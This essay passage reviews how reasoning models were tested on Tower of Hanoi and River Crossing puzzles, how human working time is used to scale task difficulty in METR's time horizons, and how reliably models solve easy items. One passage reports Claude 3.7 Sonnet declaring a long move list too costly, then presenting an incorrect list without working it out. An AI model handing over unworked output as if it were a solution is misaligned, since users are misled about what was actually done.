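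The position of the first mistake supports the same conclusion. On the eight-disk puzzle, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50, although Claude often completed all 127 moves of the seven-disk puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness caused the failures, since models normally choose each token partly by chance. When they removed this randomness from DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy collapsed at eight disks, one disk earlier than before.

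Models failed on larger towers partly because they stopped trying. Lawrence Chan (2025) reran the Hanoi test in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full list of moves would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then gave a wrong list without working it out. Shojaee and colleagues had filtered out responses in the wrong format, but a response like this would pass because it ends with a list. This behaviour, which Chan regards as good judgement about a tedious task, could also explain why reasoning became shorter on larger puzzles.

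In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a July 2025 replication, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested whether shorter answers would help. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached, and ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the output limit can't be the whole cause. However, the model still had to get every move right, and a model that starts in the middle of a solution has to work out which stage it has reached.

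When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

Shojaee and colleagues also gave models the recursive algorithm for Tower of Hanoi, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, a result they consider especially telling. We would expect this if the models already knew the algorithm, as the replies suggest, so it supports the view that they failed at carrying out the steps. To show that the result was not specific to a famous puzzle, the researchers repeated the test with Checker Jumping and again found no real improvement. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends. Following it by hand could take far more work than the solution itself, so this second test is much weaker evidence.

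### River Crossing: puzzles with no solution

The boat had two seats for two or three pairs and three seats for larger groups. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat.

The reason is that whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be on the same bank as their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. Suppose six pairs start on the left:

1. The boat can bring at most three agents over, so at most three complete pairs can be on the right.
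2. Someone must row back. If all the agents on the right return, every agent is on the left again. The only other safe choice is for one complete pair to return, which leaves at most two pairs on the right.
3. The next trip can bring one more pair, but the return trip takes one back.
4. The only other way forward is for all the remaining agents to cross together. There are at least four of them, and the boat has three seats.

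With five pairs, the three agents left at the last step just fit in the boat. A fourth seat makes the puzzle easy for any number of pairs, because two pairs can keep crossing and one pair returning.

Any answer to the impossible puzzles would have scored zero, and the original test counted these failures against the models. Opus and Lawsen wrote that models had lost credit for correctly recognising that there was no solution, but they gave no example of a model recognising this.

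The revised version of "The Illusion of Thinking" keeps only river-crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It says that larger groups change the puzzle's structure and make it less suitable for testing planning, but it doesn't acknowledge that the removed puzzles had no solution. The version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, still reports a collapse in accuracy.

The models would still fail without the impossible puzzles, because they were already failing at three pairs. *On Illusion of Thinking*, by the blogger msukhareva, makes this point while calling the impossible puzzles the biggest weakness of Apple's paper. Three pairs can cross in 11 trips, but Claude typically broke a rule by the fourth. In a sample of its reasoning on the two-pair version, it rejected safe moves as violations, then missed a real violation and declared its answer correct. Neither the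 length of the answer nor the answer checker can explain these errors.

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few crossings with more than two pairs in training. That is possible, but Chan points out that the puzzle is well known, usually under other names such as Missionaries and Cannibals.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable crossings and made small changes to Apple's prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-seat boats, which suggests that failing at three pairs was a weakness of the earlier models rather than of reasoning models in general. The model also reliably solved crossings with a four-seat boat and up to 100 pairs ("over 100" in the paper's summary).

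That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because with four seats, repeatedly sending two pairs over and one pair back gets 100 pairs across in 197 trips. Like Tower of Hanoi, this is an easy problem with a long answer, and here the model solved it. The hardest crossing was five pairs with three seats, which is the most pairs that a three-seat boat can get across and leaves very little room for error.

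### What caused each failure

| Failure | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Hanoi, 13 disks or more | Test conditions: the answer did not fit |
| Hanoi, 9 to 12 disks | A mixture: models gave up on long lists, and probably could not have completed them reliably |
| Hanoi, 8 disks | The model: it could not carry out a known method reliably |
| River Crossing, six or more pairs with three seats | Flawed items: no solution existed |
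| River Crossing, four or five pairs with three seats | The model, on items that are also hard |
| River Crossing, three pairs with two seats | The model: it misapplied the rules |
| Checker Jumping and Blocks World | Probably the model, though critics examined these puzzles less |

The eight-disk result is the most open to dispute. Someone who sees the tedious listing of moves as incidental to the skill being tested would attribute the result to test conditions. Shojaee and colleagues would not, because they wanted to measure whether models can follow logical steps. They ruled out computer code for the same reason, comparing it to using software in an exam on integration by hand.

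### What people would have shown

Neither Shojaee and colleagues nor the replication tested people on the puzzles. The Apple paper did use human results from a US mathematics competition, where people scored higher on the 2025 exams than on the 2024 ones, while models scored lower. The researchers inferred that the 2025 exams might be easier and that models might have seen the 2024 questions in training. A human baseline could have been just as useful for the puzzles.

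If people had been tested on the six-pair crossing, all of them would have failed, which would have given the researchers a reason to check whether it had a solution. A computer can check this almost instantly, because twelve people and a boat can each be on one of two banks, which makes only 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements to search.

Human successes would have mattered most on the three-pair crossing, where they could have shown that the models lacked an ability most people have.

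People's results on Tower of Hanoi would depend on the conditions. People with real disks can see the current position, whereas the models had to keep track of it in text. In a fair comparison, people would write out all 255 moves for eight disks with only pen and paper, and a single error would count as failure. Solving the puzzle with fifteen disks would take more than nine hours at one move a second, so even a small trial with people would have exposed the problem with that item.

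Marcus concedes that many people make mistakes with eight disks, and Chan doubts that he could write out 1,023 moves without an error. These are guesses, but if they are right, the failures at eight disks and above don't show that the models reason worse than people. Marcus answers that a machine should be held to the standard of a reliable computer program, which solves the puzzle easily. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead authors, told Marcus that the argument rested on how the models' reasoning went wrong and never depended on people having no limits.

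None of these studies tested a model released in 2026, so they can't show whether eight disks is still too many for newer models. Repeating the test would be easy, since a short program can generate puzzles of any size, confirm that they are solvable and find the first wrong move in a model's answer.

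## Do people and models find the same items hard?

If people had attempted Apple's puzzles, their successes would have shown which ones were solvable. Their results might also have predicted which ones the models solved, but only if people and models find the same items hard.

Suppose a test has ten items, and the share of people who solve each one ranges from 95% down to 5%. A model solves five. If the order of difficulty is the same for the model as for people, it will have solved the five that are easiest for people, and a slightly better model will probably also solve the sixth. If the two orders are unrelated, the model could have solved any five of the ten, and we can't use human solve rates to predict which others a better model will solve.

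GPT-5.6 Sol proved an open conjecture but had a poor early score on ARC-AGI-3, which shows that the order of difficulty for models sometimes differs a lot from the order for people. But one example does not show how often this happens, or whether human results are a good guide to which items models find hard within an ordinary test.

### Differential item functioning

Psychologists who design exams have a method for finding items with differential item functioning, meaning items that are harder for one group than for another group of equal overall ability. The definition requires equal ability because a weaker group will do worse on almost every item, including those that work the same way for both groups.

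Suppose 200 people and 200 models take the same test, and researchers divide them into high and low scorers by total score. There are 160 people and 40 models among the high scorers, and 40 people and 160 models among the low scorers. The table shows the share who solve each of two items.

| | Low scorers | High scorers | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1, people | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| Item 1, models | 30% | 80% | 40% |
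| Item 2, people | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| Item 2, models | 10% | 40% | 16% |

People lead by 30 points on item 1, but only because more of them are high scorers. People and models with similar total scores do equally well on it, so it shows no differential item functioning. On item 2, which might ask for the time on a pictured clock, models do worse than people with similar total scores. Among high scorers, people's odds of success are 4 to 1 and models' are 2 to 3, a sixfold difference.

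This method checks, item by item, for the measurement invariance that any shared scale of ability needs. It can't show that models are weaker overall, because it compares test takers with the same total score. If some items are unusually hard for models with a given total score, others must be unusually easy for them. The method also doesn't identify the cause of a difference, which could be a missing ability or a blurry image. It needs many test takers at each score level, which is a problem for a study with a dozen models, several from the same company.

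### Human working time as a scale

The best-known evidence that people and models find similar tasks hard comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated each task by how long skilled people took to finish it, then measured how often models succeeded at tasks of different lengths.

The suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 were single steps that took a person one to 30 seconds, 97 took between a minute and 30 hours, and seven were research projects rated at eight hours each.

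| Example task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data after inferring the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

The human participants were professionals with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the human time instead. Each model tried each task about eight times.

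The researchers then fitted this formula for each model's chance of success, *p*:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- *t* is the time people take to complete the task.
- *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it has an even chance of success.
- β (beta) is how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.
- σ (sigma) turns any number into a probability: σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

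The curve has the same shape as in item response theory, with log *h* as the ability and log *t* as the difficulty. But the difficulty comes from how long people take instead of being fitted to models' results. Each model also has its own slope, whereas in the earlier formula each item had its own.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and β = 1. For a 30-minute task, log 120 − log 30 = log 4 ≈ 1.39, so its chance of success is σ(1.39) ≈ 80%. For an eight-hour task, it is about 20%. This model's 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. For the real models in the study, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

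A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. When models can do a task, they usually finish it much faster than people do.

Models' average success fell steadily as the time people needed rose, and the logarithm of that time accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in success. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

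### How close is the agreement?

Much of the 80% figure comes from the enormous range of task lengths. Almost anything that takes a person eight hours will be harder for a model than choosing a file name. Suppose tasks were spread evenly on a log scale from one second to 30 hours, and human time explained 80% of the variation in success. If the slope and scatter were the same at every length, human time would explain only about 11% of the variation among tasks of one to eight hours.

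For tasks near a model's time horizon, how long people take is a poor guide to which ones the model will solve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon at the time was about two hours and 17 minutes. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on each run of every task, it would have succeeded in all eight runs on only 0.4% of the tasks.

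Errors in the human times explain some of this. METR's March 2026 analysis suggests that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. A task rated at two hours could really take 40 minutes, so a model that always solves it may not be showing unusual strength.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for models rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty rises steadily over most of the range but is almost flat between two and 30 minutes. A task that takes people 25 minutes is therefore hardly more difficult for models than one that takes three. One possible reason is that people doing tasks of five to 15 minutes often spent between a quarter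 and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, as Kwa and colleagues found when they watched 50 recordings of people at work.

Tasks of equal length also differ in ways that matter more to models than to people. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a situation that changes during the work. At a given length, each extra point of messiness lowered models' success rate by about eight percentage points. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the solver to work out a hidden function when each test of it was costly.

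The differences between fields are even larger. One of the paper's main authors later wrote for METR that models' horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter on computer tasks that depend on vision, partly because the models perceived images poorly. A model may therefore easily complete a coding task that takes a person ten minutes but be unable to complete an equally long task that requires clicking on the right part of a screen.

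### Whose working time?

The scale also depends on which people are timed. Kwa and colleagues gave some real problems from their own software project to both the staff who maintained it and outside contractors. The contractors took five to 18 times as long. Writing simple comments in ten files took the maintainers under five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and models failed at it in all of about 30 attempts.

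Going by the maintainers' time, this was an easy task that the models should have passed, but going by the contractor's time, it was a long task that models of that period would often fail. Across these problems, contractors' times matched the models' results reasonably well and maintainers' times did not. The sample is tiny, but METR now describes its time horizons in terms of a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project.

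The contractors, though, often struggled because they did not know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger body of code around each problem. Similar success rates can therefore come from different weaknesses, and training that removed the models' weakness would change how the problems rank in difficulty for models but not for contractors.

### The suite in late 2026

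Models have improved faster than METR can measure how long tasks take people. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of those. By May it was warning that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of the suite, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes. Results like these add almost nothing to an estimate of a horizon many hours long, so the estimate depends on the few long tasks. A METR researcher replied that the problem was real and that this model's horizon was too long for the suite to measure accurately.

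METR released a new suite on November 20, 2026, with longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its human completion times are mostly estimates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

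This weakens the new suite as evidence about human difficulty. If models succeed less often on tasks that experts expect to take longer, then experts can predict which tasks are hard for models. Someone would still have to time people on those tasks to test whether people find them hard in the same order.

The update also included tasks that call for judgement. Models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, but the staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are only a few such tasks, but they suggest that a week-long programming project can be easier for a model than work that some people do well but no program can check.

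Ordinary work shows a similar gap. Faisal describes how the writer Ramez Naam calculated models' time horizons from data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their own staff's tasks. At 80% success, Naam estimated horizons of about 16 minutes on OpenAI's tasks and nine minutes on Google DeepMind's. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give figures 41 and 33 times as high, respectively.

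### What happens to people's failures

METR sets a task's length using only the times of people who succeeded. It takes the geometric mean of those times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours (√(1 × 4)). A third person who works for six hours and fails doesn't change the result.

Only 286 of about 460 human attempts on the longer software tasks counted as successes, and on many of the longest tasks fewer than half of the people succeeded. When Kwa and colleagues applied their formula to people, counting failures as they do for models, people had a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though they had been paid to work for up to eight hours on a task. In 2025, o3's horizon of 110 minutes was already nominally longer than the human one.

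Kwa and colleagues think the 1.5 hours is artificially low and warn against comparing it directly with models' horizons. Many people seem to have failed for reasons that would not apply to a model. Some lacked the expertise for their task, and some stopped for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The payment scheme also encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to a task they were more likely to be paid for. It was also impractical to measure how people's chance of success grows with time on each task, because that would have taken far more attempts.

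METR acknowledges that leaving out people's failed attempts introduces its own bias. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours and three others are still stuck after three. METR would rate the task at two hours, although most people would need more than three. A model that solves it gets too little credit, so the method probably understates models' horizons, especially on long tasks.

Critics reply that people's failures are part of human performance. If fewer than half of METR's participants succeeded on many long tasks, then a 50% standard requires models to succeed more often on those tasks than people did. These critics would prefer to compare the success rates of models and people at each task length, even with imperfect human data.

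That comparison can give a different answer than comparing the horizons. Suppose people have a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a gentle slope of β = 0.5, while a model has a horizon of 120 minutes and β = 1.

| Task length | People succeed | Model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 63% | 80% |
| 2 hours 40 minutes | 43% | 43% |
| 8 hours | 30% | 20% |

The model has the longer horizon, but people do better on any task longer than two hours and 40 minutes.

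Whether failed attempts are included matters less for the trend than for the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published in late November 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data with the failed attempts included. Models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis did not test for one possible bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, which could distort the doubling time as well.

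METR has good reason not to treat every abandoned attempt as evidence of difficulty, but its scale therefore leaves out how often people fail, which is part of what "hard for people" usually means. A task that everyone finishes in an hour gets the same rating as one that a fifth of people finish in an hour and the rest never finish. If researchers paid people enough to keep trying, they could report both the time and the success rate, and check which better predicts what models can do.

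### Items that people find easy and models get wrong

Earlier studies found that how hard people find an item doesn't reliably predict whether a model will get it right. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared models' performance with human judgements of difficulty on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. The models did better on questions that people found easier, but no level of difficulty was low enough that people could rely on the models to make no mistakes.

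*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) used human data from 189 residents of the US and UK, and it notes that the data set has no results for individual participants. Without those results, researchers can't match people and models by total score, which a standard test for differential item functioning requires.

*GAOKAO-Eval* (2024) tested models on China's university entrance exam, using only models released before that year's exam so they could not have seen the questions. The models' accuracy changed little between easy and hard questions, instead of falling steadily as item response theory predicts, and it varied a lot among questions of similar difficulty. The mismatch was smaller for OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. All the models in both studies are now at least two years old, so the results are better evidence that the order of difficulty can differ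 between people and models than of how much it differs today.

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, from November 2026, shows where current models still fail on easy material. In one prompt, models must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, they must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the models' wrong answers were in visual perception. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual prompts than with text and symbols.

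The exam can't show how often models fail easy items in general, because its designers started with questions that models had got wrong and kept only those where a failure would look absurd to a person. Some of the disagreement between people and models therefore comes from how the questions were chosen. The 73% also depends partly on how many prompts contain pictures. But the shorter horizons on visual computer tasks suggest the same weakness, and METR did not choose those tasks to make models fail.

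Even so, by late 2026 the top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, so most items chosen to be easy for people and hard for models were also easy for the best models.

### Unable or unreliable?

A model that never solves an item, however many times it tries, cannot solve it under those conditions, while one that solves it on only some tries has some ability but is unreliable.

On Humanity's First Exam, the top five models solved every family of four related prompts when one success in four runs was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time. Across all 18 models, requiring them to be right every time lowered scores by 7.6 to 80.1 points, mostly because of tasks the models could sometimes do.

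The table shows the chance of an unbroken run of successes if each attempt is independent. Four runs of four prompts make 16 attempts.

| Success on each attempt | All 4 succeed | All 16 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 19% |
| 97% | 89% | 61% |
| 99% | 96% | 85% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 92% |

A model that is right on 97% of attempts and makes errors independently would therefore complete only 61% of the families without a mistake. The top five models completed 85.8%, so their errors must cluster in a minority of families. As a rough estimate, a model that averages 97% overall and is always right on 86% of families must succeed about 79% of the time on the other 14%.

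Independent errors could happen on any item, but users would remove most of them by repeating the question and taking the most common answer. Repetition is less effective against clustered errors, because a model that misreads a certain kind of picture may give the same wrong answer each time. However, clustered errors are easier to predict once someone has found which kinds of items the model tends to get wrong.

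Counting one success in four tries as ability is generous when a model can guess the answer. A model that can't count the mugs but picks a number from one to five at random has a 59% chance of being right at least once in four tries (1 − 0.8⁴). It would pass all four prompts in a family this way only about 12% of the time, so grouping prompts into families gives some protection against lucky guesses.

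Showing that a model can't solve an item takes more runs than most tests use. A model that solves an item 20% of the time will still fail four times in a row 41% of the time. It would fail sixteen times in a row less than 3% of the time. Even sixteen straight failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 17%, which would be too high to ignore if the task were dangerous.

People also make mistakes on easy items. METR's March 2026 analysis mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 tries. Someone with that error rate would get 16 easy items in a row right 85% to 92% of the time, about the same as the top models on Humanity's First Exam. Expecting perfect scores only from models would make them look less reliable than people when they may not be. People and models could still make different kinds of errors, since a person who miscounts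 the mugs will usually notice on a second look.

Occasional failures on easy tasks also distort METR's scale. They make the fitted curve less steep, which changes its estimates for long tasks as well. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

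Someone delegating work to a model may need it to succeed 99% of the time, but no current suite can measure a horizon at that level. The METR author quoted above estimates that measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.
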